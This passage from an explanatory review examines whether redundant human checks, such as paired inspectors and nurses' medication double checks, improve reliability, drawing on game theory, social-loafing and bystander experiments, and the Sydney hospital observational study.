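Varian contrasted these cases with a "weakest link" system, which is only as reliable as its least careful member. Two inspectors who each examine a different half of an aircraft are in roughly this position. Because neither can catch what the other misses, there is no backup and no temptation to free-ride.

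### The volunteer's dilemma

In these models people choose how carefully to look. In other cases they have already seen the problem and only have to decide whether to act, for example by stopping a production line. Diekmann (1985) analysed this decision as a game in *Volunteer's Dilemma* and linked it to the diffusion of responsibility. Everyone benefits if at least one person acts, but acting is a burden on whoever does it. Each person would act if nobody else would, but would prefer to leave it to somebody else.

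Let the loss if nobody acts be 1 and the cost of acting be *c*, which is less than 1. In the equilibrium where everyone behaves alike, each person must be indifferent between acting and doing nothing, so the chance that all the others do nothing must equal *c*. With *n* people, each therefore does nothing with probability *c* raised to the power 1/(*n* − 1), and the probability that nobody acts is *c* raised to the power *n*/(*n* − 1).

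Guha (2020), in *Revisiting the volunteer's dilemma*, calculated how often people act when the cost of acting is a tenth of the loss if nobody does. With two people, each acts 90% of the time, and nobody acts in 1% of cases. Those figures are 44% and 5.6% with five people, and 23% and almost 8% with ten. One person alone would always act, so every group in this model is less reliable than an individual.

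Experiments support the first half of the prediction better than the second. *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Goeree, Holt and Smith, 2017) found that individuals volunteered less often in larger groups, but that groups with no volunteer became rarer, not more common as predicted. *Yes, I'll do it* (Kopányi-Peuker, 2018) reports a larger experiment in which 648 people played once for a benefit of €10, and volunteering cost either €5 or €8. At the lower cost, 67% of three-person groups had a volunteer, close to the prediction. In groups of 15, the theory implies that each person volunteers about 5% of the time and about half the groups have a volunteer, but 20% of people volunteered, and all 16 groups of 15 or more had at least one volunteer at either cost.

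The theory seems to go wrong because it requires almost everyone in a large group to hold back. Goeree and colleagues could explain their results by adding some randomness to people's choices, while Guha assumed that some people always prepare for the worst and so always act. On either account, a few people who don't calculate as the theory expects are enough for a large group to succeed. This is encouraging for workers who have to report a fault they have already seen. It applies less to people who have to find one, because pressing a button in a laboratory takes no sustained attention, and a volunteer in the game always succeeds.

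### Checkers and overseers with their own aims

A manager may also use several agents because she doesn't trust any of them. Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, modelled a political leader who decides how many agencies should handle a task, knowing that their aims may differ from hers. Redundancy can help her get her way when they do. It helps less if even one agency largely shares her aims, and several agencies may then achieve less than one because each can leave the work to the others. She may not need a second agency if she can take the task away from the first. This implies that duplicate safety checks are easier to justify as protection against a checker with the wrong motives than as a way to get more out of one with the right motives.

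The overseers can free-ride too. In *Multiple Principals and Oversight of Bureaucratic Policy-Making*, Gailmard showed that when several legislators can each investigate an agency, and the others learn whatever one finds, they may together investigate less than they would all like.

### Norms, private penalties and doubt

The checkers in Cheng's model care only about their own effort and a penalty that everyone shares. Many real checkers would also be ashamed to pass a faulty item, even if a colleague later caught it. A nurse who checks every dose fully because that is what nurses do will not respond to a second nurse as the model predicts. Guha describes an extension of the volunteer's dilemma in which guilt makes people more willing to act, and a person may even become more likely to act as the group grows, up to a point.

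Employers can also penalise people for their own misses. If each checker faced the full penalty for every fault they missed, and none for the pair's failures, having a partner wouldn't change their effort, and the pair would find 91% of faults. A smaller personal penalty would still help. In the steady-search example, if checkers face the shared penalty for a system failure plus half that penalty for each personal miss, a lone checker finds 80% of faults and a pair finds 88%. But employers can only penalise misses that someone discovers, and the last checker's may stay hidden until something breaks.

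Finally, these models assume that people correctly predict what their colleagues will do. If each partner in the steady-search example thinks there is an even chance that the other isn't checking at all, each finds 58% of the faults instead of 45%. If both are in fact checking, they find 82% together. But a checker who slackens to 45% while relying on a colleague who has been moved to another job, or who signs without looking, finds 25 percentage points fewer faults than someone who knows that nobody else will check.

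## Do people try less hard when work is shared?

The economic models predict that checkers try less hard when effort brings them less reward. Psychologists have measured effort directly, though usually in tasks much simpler than checking. Max Ringelmann made the earliest measurements by asking workers to pull on a rope as hard as they could. Workers pulling alone averaged 63 kg of force. Groups of three pulled 160 kg, or 85% of three times the solo average, and groups of eight pulled 248 kg, or 49% of eight times that average.

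Latane, Williams and Harkins (1979), in *Many Hands Make Light the Work*, took these figures from a 1927 German summary and mistook Ringelmann for a German psychologist who had never managed to publish. After the original report turned up, Kravitz and Martin (1986) explained in *Ringelmann rediscovered* that Ringelmann was a French agricultural engineer who collected his data in the 1880s, mainly to find out how workers should push or pull a load. He blamed the groups' poor results on coordination, although he knew that motivation might play a part.

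Coordination suffers when people pull at slightly different moments or in slightly different directions. This hardly matters when two people read a label separately, so only the loss of effort is relevant to redundant checks.

### Separating lost effort from poor coordination

Ingham, Levinger and colleagues (1974) blindfolded people who were pulling a rope alone and let them believe that others were pulling with them. According to Latane and colleagues' summary, people pulled at 90% of their solo strength when they thought they had one partner, and at 85% when they thought they had more. Real pairs pulled at 91% and real groups of six at 78%. Latane and colleagues inferred that lost effort explained virtually all of the decline. That fits the results for pairs, but in groups of six, lost effort explains only about two-thirds of the decline.

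The experiment also had a flaw. People who weren't pulling stood and watched, so someone who pulled alone had the largest audience. He may have tried harder because more people were watching, in which case the people pulling in groups weren't slacking.

Latane and colleagues tested clapping and shouting instead of rope-pulling. In their first experiment, male students at Ohio State University made as much noise as they could for five seconds at a time, while a meter measured the sound. Pairs produced 71% of the combined sound pressure their members produced alone, groups of four 51%, and groups of six 40%. As with rope-pulling, some of this drop could come from poor coordination rather than less effort, because when people shout together, sound waves partly cancel and voices peak at different moments.

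In the second experiment, 36 students wore blindfolds and headphones that played a recording of people shouting, so they couldn't see or hear one another. On some trials, one student heard through his headphones that others would shout with him, while everyone else heard that he would shout alone. Because he was actually shouting alone, any drop in his output on those trials had to come from reduced effort. The size of the audience stayed the same.

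When students believed they were shouting with one other person, they shouted 82% as intensely as they did alone. When they believed they were shouting with five others, this fell to 74%. When people really did shout together, output per person was 66% of the solo level in pairs and 36% in groups of six. Latane and colleagues concluded that loafing caused half the shortfall and poor coordination the other half. Loafing does account for about half the shortfall in pairs (18 of 34 percentage points), but in groups of six it accounts for only 26 of 64.

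Shouting effort fell by 18 points with the first partner and by only 8 more with the next four combined. Sagan's model of nuclear guards doesn't level off like this, and even Bunn's gentler 0.85 rule would leave six people at 44% of their solo level. If checkers' detection rates fell in the same proportion as the shouting, two people who would each find 70% of faults alone would find 57% each and 82% together. This is only an illustration, because searching for faults differs from shouting, but the drop in each person's rate is about half of what would cancel the benefit of a second check.

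Part of the effect may come from the experiment's design. Each student shouted both alone and in groups, and only the solo trials showed how loud he was. Latane and colleagues suggest that students may have saved their strength for the trials on which they could earn credit. Someone whose shift mixes shared checks with other work could likewise save effort for the other work.

### When loafing grows and when it disappears

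In 1993 the psychologists Steven Karau and Kipling Williams combined the results of 78 studies. On average, people put in 0.44 standard deviations less effort in a group than alone. This means the typical group member worked harder than only about a third of people working alone. The drop in effort was smaller when someone could evaluate each person's contribution, when the task meant something to the participants, and when they expected their co-workers to do badly. It was also smaller among women than among men, and in East Asian countries than in Western ones.

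Karau and Williams explained this pattern with their collective effort model. People work hard if they expect that trying will improve their own performance, that their performance will affect the group's result, and that the group's result will bring them something they value. The model multiplies these expectations, so effort is low if any of them is close to zero.

In a rope pull, every extra kilogram of force adds to the group's total. In a redundant check, a person's own performance affects the group's result less because, as in Cheng's model, a partner may catch the same fault anyway. Under the collective effort model, checkers therefore have a stronger reason to loaf than rope pullers do. Cymek predicted loafing in double inspection partly for this reason.

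By contrast, a much larger meta-analysis, *Together, everyone achieves more-or, less?* (Torka, Mazei and Hüffmeier, 2021), found no overall effect of teamwork on effort. It compared individual work with teamwork using 622 effect sizes and a combined sample of 320,632. People worked harder or less hard in teams depending mainly on whether the team could do without their contribution and whether they could compare themselves with their teammates. Whether their work could be evaluated also mattered. Unlike Karau and Williams, Torka and colleagues did not find that the meaningfulness of the task made a difference.

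The two averages are compatible because Torka and colleagues deliberately combined research on lost effort with research on extra effort. An average across experiments depends partly on which situations researchers chose to create. An average of zero also shouldn't much reassure anyone who runs a double check, because the purpose of redundancy is to let the team do without any one person's contribution.

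In a relay race, no teammate can make up for a swimmer who doesn't swim, and everybody at the pool can see who was slow. Hüffmeier, Filusch and colleagues, in *On the Boundary Conditions of Effort Losses and Effort Gains*, analysed 302,576 performances in individual and relay races and reported evidence that teams can bring out extra effort.

Loafing can also be substantial in more complicated work. *An Experimental Study of Team Size and Performance on a Complex Task* measured effort by counting each person's actions, weighted by how long such actions usually took. People in the largest teams put in roughly 30% less effort than people who worked independently.

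### Reasons to work harder in company

Being watched can increase effort. In 1898 Norman Triplett showed that children wound a fishing reel faster when racing a competitor than when alone, and hundreds of studies have since examined this effect, known as social facilitation. It can coexist with loafing because a competitor or an audience makes a person's performance easier to notice, while adding everyone's output into one total hides it.

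People sometimes work harder in a group to make up for a partner they expect to do poorly, which psychologists call social compensation. In experiments that Williams and Karau published in 1991, students listed as many uses for an object as they could. When the task seemed important, students who expected a poor partner listed more uses if the experimenters pooled the scores than if they counted each person's separately.

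But low expectations can also have the opposite effect. Latane and colleagues proposed that students shouted less in groups because they suspected the others of shirking and saw no reason to work hard for them. The collective effort model allows for both reactions, because people who care about the result will make up for a weak partner, while those who care only about doing a fair share will match his effort. A nurse who distrusts a colleague's arithmetic presumably cares whether the patient gets the right dose, so compensation seems more likely on a ward. Compensation also implies that a reputation for competence has a drawback, because people have no reason to make up for a partner they trust.

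### Bystanders

Rope pullers differ only in how hard they pull, but people in an emergency may do nothing at all. Darley and Latane (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, had students in separate rooms discuss college life over an intercom. The other voices each student heard were recordings, and one speaker then seemed to have a seizure. The intercom carried only one voice at a time, so participants couldn't find out whether anyone else was helping. The researchers timed how long each participant took to leave the room and report the emergency.

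The last column of this table gives the chance that at least one bystander would respond. Darley and Latane calculated such chances with the formula that underlies Sagan's table of guards.

| Bystanders, including the participant | Participants who responded before the seizure ended | Average response time | Chance that at least one bystander would respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 52 seconds | 85% |
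| 2 | 62% | 93 seconds | 86% |
| 5 | 31% | 166 seconds | 84% |

Each person in a group of five was much less likely to respond than a lone bystander, but a group of five has five chances to produce a helper. These two effects cancelled almost exactly, much as they do in Cheng's model when every minute of searching yields the same share of faults. The match is this close partly by luck, because two of the conditions had only 13 participants each and the other had 26.

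A group can still be reliable when each member is slow to respond, if the victim can wait. After 45 seconds, about half of the lone bystanders had responded, while the calculated chance of help from a group of five was zero. When the experiment ended after six minutes, every lone bystander had responded, and so had 62% of those who believed that four others were listening. At that rate, a group of five would almost certainly have included at least one person who helped.

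Later research confirmed that individuals hold back. Fischer, Krueger and colleagues (2011), in *The Bystander-Effect*, combined 105 effect sizes from more than 7,700 people and found that the presence of others reduced helping by 0.35 standard deviations. The reduction was smaller when the bystanders knew one another. It was also smaller when the others were genuine participants rather than accomplices told to stay passive, so some of the classic results probably overstate how much the presence of others normally discourages helping.

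The effect was also weaker when the situation was dangerous. The Psychologist describes an experiment in which participants saw a man become violent towards a woman. When he was small and skinny, 50% of participants who were alone went to help, but only 6% of those with company did. When he was large and brutish, the figures were 44% and 40%. Fischer and colleagues suggest that people recognise a dangerous emergency more quickly and clearly than a less dangerous one. However, *A golden age of behavioural social psychology?*, a review of research using camera footage, cites work that found no relation on real streets between how dangerous a situation was and how likely bystanders were to intervene.

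Whether the victim gets help is a separate matter. Stalder's *Revisiting the issue of safety in numbers* reanalysed a 1981 review of bystander experiments and found that when bystanders could not communicate freely, victims were more likely to get help from a group than from one person, and help became more likely as groups grew. When bystanders could communicate fully, a larger group made no difference. People who can see one another may each take the others' calm as a sign that nothing is wrong. This is a reason to keep checkers apart, even if it doesn't make them try harder.

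In *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues studied security-camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, ranging from heated disagreements to serious violence. At least one bystander tried to calm the conflict in 90.9% of cases. Each additional bystander was associated with about 10% higher odds that someone would step in.

An average of 16.3 people were present and 3.8 intervened, so roughly three-quarters of the bystanders did nothing. The footage can't show whether those people would have acted if they had been alone, and Philpot and colleagues say they did not test this. Their result is good evidence that someone in a crowd usually helps, but we can learn little from it about how much responsibility each bystander felt.

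### How much of this applies to trained checkers?

Most of these experiments used students who were strangers to each other, had no training in the task and lost nothing if they did it badly. Professional checkers should loaf less, because they sign for their work and can often imagine the harm a mistake would do. Belonging to the same group may also reduce loafing. *The responsive bystander* reports experiments in which women gave more help to a female victim when they were in larger groups, although men did not.

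Other differences suggest that people loaf more at work than in the laboratory. A nurse who shortens a double check gains time for another patient, which is a stronger incentive than the little rest a student gets from shouting at half strength. The laboratory tasks also lasted only minutes, so participants couldn't learn, as staff can over months of uneventful checks, that a partner's work is nearly always correct. Latane and colleagues cite two factory studies, from 1949 and 1952, in which workers in larger groups produced less per person, but those results could reflect poor coordination as well as reduced effort.

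The reassuring evidence from crowds and the volunteer's dilemma applies less well to faults that someone still has to find. It also applies less well when there is little time to act. A bystander who hesitates for a minute can still step in, but a double check may be over in seconds. In that respect, a double check is closer to the first 45 seconds of the seizure experiment, when groups did worse than individuals, than to the end, when groups had caught up.

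Latane and colleagues describe a 1977 experiment that is the closest of these early ones to checking. People who evaluated poems and editorials reported less mental effort when they were among other anonymous evaluators than when they alone were responsible. Judging a text is much more like checking a prescription than shouting is, but the experiment relied on people's own reports of their effort.

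People's own reports of how groups affect their behavior are unreliable. Torka and colleagues found that people reported working harder in a team when they had done so, but their accounts did not reveal when they had worked less hard. In Darley and Latane's seizure experiment, participants in groups said they had been aware of the other listeners but that this had not affected what they did. If a hospital asks its nurses whether they relax during double checks, most will probably say no, even if they do relax.

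## Do two inspectors find more than one?

People don't reliably report how much effort they make, so psychologists at the Technical University of Berlin built computer tasks that log every check. Their experiments compare people who check alone with people who believe a partner is checking the same items. When two people watched a machine at the same time, each checked less than a person working alone, and the pair did little or no better than one person. Pairs who inspected one after the other found more than individuals did, even when the second inspector made less effort.

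### Two people watching one machine

The monitoring experiments simulate the control room of a chemical plant. In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, 2016), 36 people, all but one of them students, did three jobs at once for 48 minutes. They ordered chemicals, which meant doing subtraction within ten seconds, and opened and closed valves to change the coolant in two tanks. They also supervised an automated system that diagnosed the state of one reaction chamber after another and proposed what to do about it. Participants could verify a diagnosis by clicking on two readings. If they didn't click within five seconds, the chamber disappeared and the next one arrived, so doing nothing was easiest.

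Some participants did all three jobs alone. The others shared the third job with a partner who sat behind a partition. The experimenters told them that only the team's result mattered, and that a diagnosis checked by either partner would count as checked for both. The automated system never made a mistake, because the researchers wanted people to learn to trust it. The experiment therefore measured how many diagnoses people checked, not how many faults they found.

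People working alone fully checked 112 of the 144 diagnoses on average, while people who shared the job each checked 85, or 25% fewer. Together, the two partners covered 125. They would have covered about 137 if each had checked as often as a solo participant and chosen their checks independently. The proportion each person checked fell from 78% when working alone to 59% with a partner. By the break-even calculation, it would have had to fall to 53% before the second person added nothing.

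The difference between 125 and 112 was not statistically significant, and Cymek and colleagues concluded that loafing had largely cancelled the benefit of a second person. The averages fit that conclusion, but the experiment was too small to rule out a useful gain. If the groups were equal in size, there were only nine pairs. Judging from the published statistics, the researchers also seem to have counted each pair twice, once for each member.

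More worryingly, participants with a partner checked slightly less as the session went on, while solo participants checked slightly more. Pairs had a clear lead for the first eight minutes, but most of it then disappeared. The two groups reported about the same motivation but differed in how strongly they agreed that they alone were responsible for the monitoring, which shows that they had understood the arrangement.

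Two earlier experiments, by Domeinski and colleagues (2007) and by Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel (2013, *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*), used a similar simulation. Both found that people who shared the monitoring checked less and were more likely to miss a failure than people who worked alone. Neither compared a pair's combined result with one person's. That comparison would have been difficult anyway, because people working alone checked almost everything, which left a pair little room to do better.

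How hard people work also depends on what they have heard about their partner. Bertović (2016), in *Human Factors in Non-Destructive Testing (NDT)*, describes a 2011 study by Marold in which participants put in less effort than people working alone when they heard that their partner was motivated to do well, or heard nothing about the partner. Those who heard that their partner might loaf worked harder to make up for it, an example of social compensation.

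### What individual feedback changed

The 2013 experiment had 46 participants and included a third group, who shared the monitoring but expected the experimenters to give them feedback on their individual performance. This group checked significantly more than those who shared the job without expecting feedback. Manzey and colleagues concluded that expecting feedback had reduced loafing.

*Redundant Automation Monitoring* followed this up in 2018 with two experiments that also measured what the pair achieved together. Participants who expected only a team evaluation found 25% fewer automation failures than people working alone, and the pair did no better than one person. Participants who expected individual feedback checked about as much as solo participants and found about as many failures, so their pairs did better than one person. The feedback was due only after the experiment, so the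 difference must have come from expecting it and not from anything it taught them.

If partners miss failures independently, each person finding 25% fewer failures would cancel the benefit of a second person only when someone working alone finds about 89% of failures or more. People who find 70% alone would each find 52.5% in a pair, but together they would still find 77%. So either the solo participants were very good at this task, or partners tended to miss the same failures, or the pairs had a modest advantage that the experiments were too small to detect. Two studies of flight-simulator crews had also found no advantage for pairs, but they did not measure effort.

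### One inspector after another

In *Redundant systems influences on performance*, an early experiment on sequential checking, Conte and Jacobs had people look for errors in a document. According to Cymek's summary, people who knew that a highly reliable person had already reviewed the document spent less time on it and missed more errors, but people who followed a less reliable reviewer did not. Conte and Jacobs also found that accountability could make people more accurate and more willing to spend time on the task.

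Cymek and Manzey (2022) then tested sequential checking in the chemical plant, where participants again had three jobs, one of them quality control. In the blinded version, nobody saw a partner's ratings, and neither the first nor the second checker loafed. In the unblinded version, the second checkers saw the ratings of a highly reliable partner, checked substantially less, and found fewer defects than they otherwise would have. The first checkers, who knew that a partner would see their ratings, kept up their effort.

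The second checkers did not put the effort they saved into the job that was theirs alone, which is evidence against the idea that people skimp on shared work to do their own work better. Pairs still checked more chemicals and found more defects than individuals did, in both the unblinded and blinded versions.

Participants in Cymek's 2024 experiments had no competing jobs. In a task that imitated mammography, they searched grainy images for the letter E and had to ignore the letter F. They saw four images at a time and sharpened them piece by piece with the mouse. Only 32 of the 320 images contained targets, 36 in all. The frame around the images turned yellow after 24 seconds and pink after 36. Participants could take as long as they liked, but they were asked to find every target and to keep the frame from turning pink.

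Inspectors assigned to pairs had to log in at the same moment as their supposed partner, and the second inspector then waited about eight minutes for the first batch of images. The computers were not connected, but an icon flashed now and then to suggest that files were moving between them. Cymek calculated each pair's score by combining what a first and a second inspector had found separately.

| | Alone | First inspector | Second inspector | Pair |
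|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Blinded experiment** | | | | |
| Image area inspected | 89% | 89% | 87% | 98% |
| Targets found | 40% | 50% | 46% | 71% |
| **Unblinded experiment** | | | | |
| Image area inspected | 89% | 91% | 87% | 98% |
| Seconds per image | 7.6 | 8.9 | 7.0 | 16.0 |
| Targets found in the last 80 images | 36% | 44% | 34% | 67% |
| False alarms in 320 images | 1.6 | 3.8 | 0.4 | 4.3 |

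In the blinded experiment, which had 60 participants after exclusions, neither inspector loafed, though Cymek had expected both to. Inspectors with partners searched as much of each image as people working alone, took about as long, and found slightly more targets, though that difference could easily be chance. Everyone got faster as the session went on, from 8.8 seconds per image in the first quarter to 6.9 in the last, but having a partner didn't make people speed up more.

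Two people who each find 40% of targets independently would find 64% together. The pairs found 71% because their members did a little better individually than the solo participants, not because they were especially good at finding what their partners missed. Members found 50% and 46% of targets on their own, which would give about 73% together if their misses were independent. The small difference suggests that partners missed the same targets only slightly more often than chance would produce.

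A pair also spent twice as much time on each image, and the experiment did not test one person working alone for twice as long. If searching turns up targets at a steady rate, as in one version of Cheng's model, someone who finds 40% in eight seconds would find 64% in sixteen. On that assumption, most of the pair's advantage came from the extra time, and an employer could get that part by telling one inspector to slow down. A second person helps more than extra time if each inspector has habits that make them miss the same sort of target however long they look.

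### The second inspector who sees the marks

In the unblinded experiment, which had 57 participants, second inspectors saw marks that they believed their partner had made, but Cymek had scripted the marks. In the first 240 images, the marks identified every target and nothing else. The last 80 images had no marks, as if a reliable partner had become tired.

The second inspectors spent significantly less time on each image than the first inspectors. They also spent 8% less time than people working alone, but that difference was not significant, so this was not clear evidence of social loafing as it is usually defined. The first inspectors spent 17% longer than people working alone. That difference just missed significance, but it fits the idea that people take more care if a colleague will see their work.

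The test of what second inspectors missed was lenient, because they could add to their partner's finds only in the last 80 images, where the sudden absence of marks may have alerted them. They covered slightly more of each of those images, while other people covered less, and Cymek attributes the increase to the partner's misses. An inspector whose colleague misses one target in twenty would get no such warning.

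The pair's result of 67% is also somewhat artificial. It combines the targets found by the real first inspectors, who found less than half, with those found by second inspectors whose partner seemed excellent. In a real pair, the second inspector would have seen the first's poor results and might have worked harder. But a more reliable first inspector would have left the second with less to find.

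Second inspectors seem to have known they were making less effort. When asked whether they had worked as hard as they would have alone, they gave an average rating of 5.2 out of 7, compared with 6.1 among first inspectors, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Cymek reads this as a sign that people chose a quicker way of checking. If so, people may recognise their own loafing in a double check more easily than earlier research on teams implied.

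### Why did only some checkers slacken?

| Experiment | Set-up | Did people check less than those working alone? | Did the pair do better than one person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cymek and colleagues | Parallel, with other jobs | Yes | Slightly, but not significantly |
| *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, team result only | Parallel, with other jobs | Yes | No |
| The same, with individual feedback expected | Parallel, with other jobs | No | Yes |
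| Cymek and Manzey, blinded | Sequential, with other jobs | No | Yes |
| Cymek and Manzey, unblinded | Sequential, with other jobs | Only the second checker | Yes |
| Cymek, blinded | Sequential, no other job | No | Yes |
| Cymek, unblinded | Sequential, no other job | Not significantly | Yes |

Anonymity alone does not explain the pattern. Nobody loafed in the blinded image search, even though the experimenters told pairs that only their combined result would count, much as they had in the monitoring experiments.

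A more likely explanation is that a second person seemed more necessary in the image search than in the 2016 monitoring task. In the monitoring task, anyone who clicked on two readings knew whether the diagnosis was right, so one diligent person could do the whole job. In the image search, even people who uncovered nearly 90% of the area missed more than half the targets. The collective effort model predicts that people loaf less when they think their own work will affect the result, and the people searching the images had good reason to think theirs would.

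How much partners can slacken before a pair does worse than one person also depends on how hard the task is. If one person finds only 40% of the targets, each partner has to fall below 23% before the pair does worse. If the image searchers had slackened by a quarter, as the people monitoring the plant did, their pairs would still have found 51%.

Working at the same time as a partner may also encourage loafing. The blinded quality-control task resembled the monitoring task in setting and workload, but only the monitors loafed. Perhaps people find it easier to leave something to a partner who is looking at it now than to one who will look at it later. This is guesswork, since none of these experiments compared working at the same time with working in turn on the same task.

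The evidence suggests that second checkers relax when they can see the first checker's results and find them reliable. They made less effort when a partner's visible work was excellent. In an experiment by Bertović on ultrasonic testing, the first inspector's visible work was mediocre, and telling people that this partner was highly experienced did not make them find fewer defects. They apparently judged their partner by the results they could see.

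Competing jobs may explain why the second checkers slackened so much more in the chemical plant than in the image search. Cymek thought that a heavy workload might encourage people to rely on a partner, but she also saw reasons to expect the opposite. A person with three jobs may assume that the partner is overstretched too and needs the help. The image search also offered second inspectors an easier shortcut, because each mark showed exactly where the suspected target was, while the alerts in the chemical plant indicated only that something was wrong with a product. This shortcut should have led to more loafing in the image search, but there was less. The result fits the workload explanation but can't confirm it, because the two tasks differed in many other ways.

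### More finds and more false alarms

A pair that reports everything either member marks will usually raise more false alarms than one person. In the blinded image search, pairs raised 3.0 false alarms over the whole session and solo inspectors raised 1.6. That increase was small compared with the benefit, since the pairs also found about 11 more of the 36 targets.

A second inspector would add more false alarms for each extra target found in breast screening, where targets are much rarer. If four images in a thousand contained a target, and people detected targets and raised false alarms at the same rates as in the experiment, there would be three or four more false alarms for every extra target found. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, and a missed cancer is usually far worse than an unnecessary follow-up.

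In the unblinded experiment, nearly all of the pair's false alarms came from the first inspectors. The second inspectors raised fewer than people working alone, perhaps because they assumed their partner would have marked a doubtful shape if it were a target. That assumption prevents false alarms but could also lead them to dismiss a real target. Second inspectors could remove marks they disagreed with, but the scripted marks they saw included none of the first inspectors' false alarms. They might have removed some of those false alarms if they had seen them, so the total of 4.3 probably overstates how many an unblinded pair would raise.

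Pairs can also combine their judgements in other ways. The Association for Psychological Science's *Harnessing the Power of the Crowd Could Improve Screening Accuracy* describes an experiment in which 16 people without security training looked for a target in images of nine objects, each shown for half a second. When the researchers combined the judgements of two people who had worked separately, detection improved and false alarms fell. Pairing people whose patterns of judgement differed helped. Extra false alarms therefore come largely from accepting every mark that either person makes, and an organisation that wants fewer can choose another rule.

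### Would professionals behave the same way?

McMullan, Urwin and colleagues (2023), in *Are two-person checks more effective than one-person checks for safety critical tasks*, reviewed nine studies from outside healthcare, including some on aviation, chemical manufacturing, proofreading and visual search. They reported that two people detected errors no better than one in any of the nine. The sequential experiments from Berlin contradict that as a general rule. Such a count is also hard to interpret when studies are small or when, like the monitoring experiments of 2007 and 2013, they do not compare a pair's combined score with one person's.

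Small samples also weaken the reassuring results. Cymek chose a sample large enough to detect large differences between groups. Karau and Williams found an average social loafing effect of 0.44 standard deviations. With about 20 people per group, an effect of that size would reach statistical significance only about a quarter of the time. The results of the blinded image search therefore make severe loafing unlikely but don't rule out a moderate amount.

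The participants were mostly students and did not know their partners. The image-search sessions lasted about an hour, and participants knew that researchers were recording what they did. In Robohub's *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks*, about an experiment with a robot as first inspector, the Berlin researchers say that people who know they are being watched may not loaf as they would at work. They expect motivation to fall much more in long, routine shifts with little feedback, and Cymek wants to test this with skilled workers in real workplaces.

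Nobody seems to have done so yet for the image search. The rail-control simulation by McMullan and colleagues, published online in December 2025, is larger than any of the Berlin experiments. People were more accurate when they only had to match information than when they had to analyse it, and interruptions made no measurable difference. But everyone worked in pairs, so the experiment can't show whether pairs find more than people working alone, or whether either partner loafed.

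Other psychologists expect less loafing at work than in the laboratory. According to the title of a 2022 paper by Hüffmeier and colleagues, listed in the University of Münster's *Teamarbeit und Synergie in Gruppen*, group members in field settings often "show effort gains instead of social loafing". The Münster group attributes such gains mainly to people's sense that their teammates can't do without them. A second inspector who follows a reliable colleague has little reason to feel that way.

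## Do double checks by nurses prevent medication errors?

In the laboratory, second checkers relaxed when they could see a reliable partner's results. On hospital wards, second checkers nearly always see or hear their partner's results. Researchers who watched nurses give 5,140 doses at a children's hospital in Sydney found no clear benefit from required double checks. An older, larger trial recorded somewhat fewer errors with double checks, and in simulations pairs of nurses have found more errors than single nurses. It is hard to tell how much social loafing contributed to the lack of clear benefit in Sydney.

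### How a double check runs on a ward

Suppose a doctor prescribes 15 mg of paracetamol per kilogram for a child who weighs 12 kg. The nurse works out a dose of 180 mg. The bottle contains 120 mg per 5 ml, so the nurse draws up 7.5 ml and then looks for a colleague to double-check it.

At the Sydney children's hospital that Westbrook and colleagues studied, the second nurse had to check the prescription, the dose for the child's weight, the time of the last dose, the drug, the calculation, the amount in the syringe and the child's identity. The policy forbade the two nurses from telling each other any of these details before or during the check.

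The way a nurse asks for a double check can keep the second check from being independent. Halligan, Shamsan, Wilson and colleagues (2026) surveyed medication safety officers at English hospitals for *Double-checking in the safe administration of medicines*. One officer suspected that nurses often ask "can you check this morphine?" rather than "what is this?", which primes the colleague to expect morphine.

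Double checks can also fail at the dose calculation, because the colleague may read through the first nurse's working instead of calculating the dose again. Zhao and colleagues describe a British children's hospital where nurses double-checked most steps at least 90% of the time, but dose calculations only 30% of the time. According to Patient Safety Solutions' *More Caution on Double Checks* (2020), people typically get simple arithmetic wrong 1% to 3% of the time, so two people who calculate separately should seldom both make a mistake.

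A double check can also end too early. Newly graduated nurses in an Australian hospital double-checked 97% of the drugs that required it during preparation, but only 80% at the bedside, where the check required an extra trip. If the first nurse then sets an infusion pump wrongly, the second may no longer be there to catch the mistake.

Many hospitals do little to explain how staff should double-check medications. Halligan and colleagues obtained usable policies from 82 English hospital trusts. All of them required double checks for at least some controlled drugs, such as opioids, and 63% required the check to be independent. Only 26% explained how to do an independent check or why independence matters.

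Staff may not know the procedure well either. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, Hannou, Nicorici and colleagues (2025) watched 86 pairs of staff at a Swiss hospital prepare morphine for a mannequin. The hospital required independent double checks for opioids, and the participants knew that assessors were watching, but the typical pair did only one of the seven things the assessors were looking for. About half checked the dose, 24% checked the patient's identity and 9% checked the route. Pairs of doctors, more than a quarter of the sample, did no better than the others. Before the exercise, only 22% of participants rated their knowledge of the safety rules as high.

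### What observers saw in Sydney

Westbrook and colleagues followed 298 nurses as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 children on nine wards in 2016. The observers had backgrounds in nursing or pharmacy and recorded what each nurse gave and how the nurses checked it, without seeing the patients' charts. A reviewer who did not know how the nurses had checked each dose then compared what each nurse gave with the charts to find errors. This method finds many errors that staff never notice or report.

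Of the 3,563 doses that required an independent double check, only 36 (1%) got one. For 3,296 (92.5%), the nurses did a primed check, meaning that one nurse gave away the answer at one or more steps. The remaining 231 got an incomplete double check or none at all. Some primed checks may have been largely independent, since giving away the answer at a single step was enough for a check to count as primed.

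Nurses could choose whether to double-check the other 1,577 doses, which were mostly creams, vitamins, inhaled drugs and oral antibiotics. They double-checked 416 of them, but did so independently for only seven.

| | Errors per 100 doses, single check | Errors per 100 doses, double check | Odds ratio for any error (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double check required | 71 | 72 | 0.89 (0.65 to 1.21) |
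| Double check optional | 37 | 29 | 0.71 (0.54 to 0.95) |

An odds ratio below 1 means double-checked doses were less likely to contain an error. The researchers adjusted these ratios for 13 characteristics of patients, nurses and circumstances. They counted any departure, except giving a drug at the wrong time, from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy as an error. Most errors were minor, but among doses that required a double check, 11% of double-checked doses and 13% of single-checked ones had errors that could have caused at least moderate harm.

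Westbrook and colleagues concluded that the required checks, as nurses did them, gave no additional safety benefit. This conclusion is slightly too strong, because the single-checked group contained only 231 doses, some of which had received part of a double check. The interval is compatible with double checks cutting the odds of an error by a third or raising them by a fifth. The study can't show whether independent checks work, because there were too few to analyse separately.

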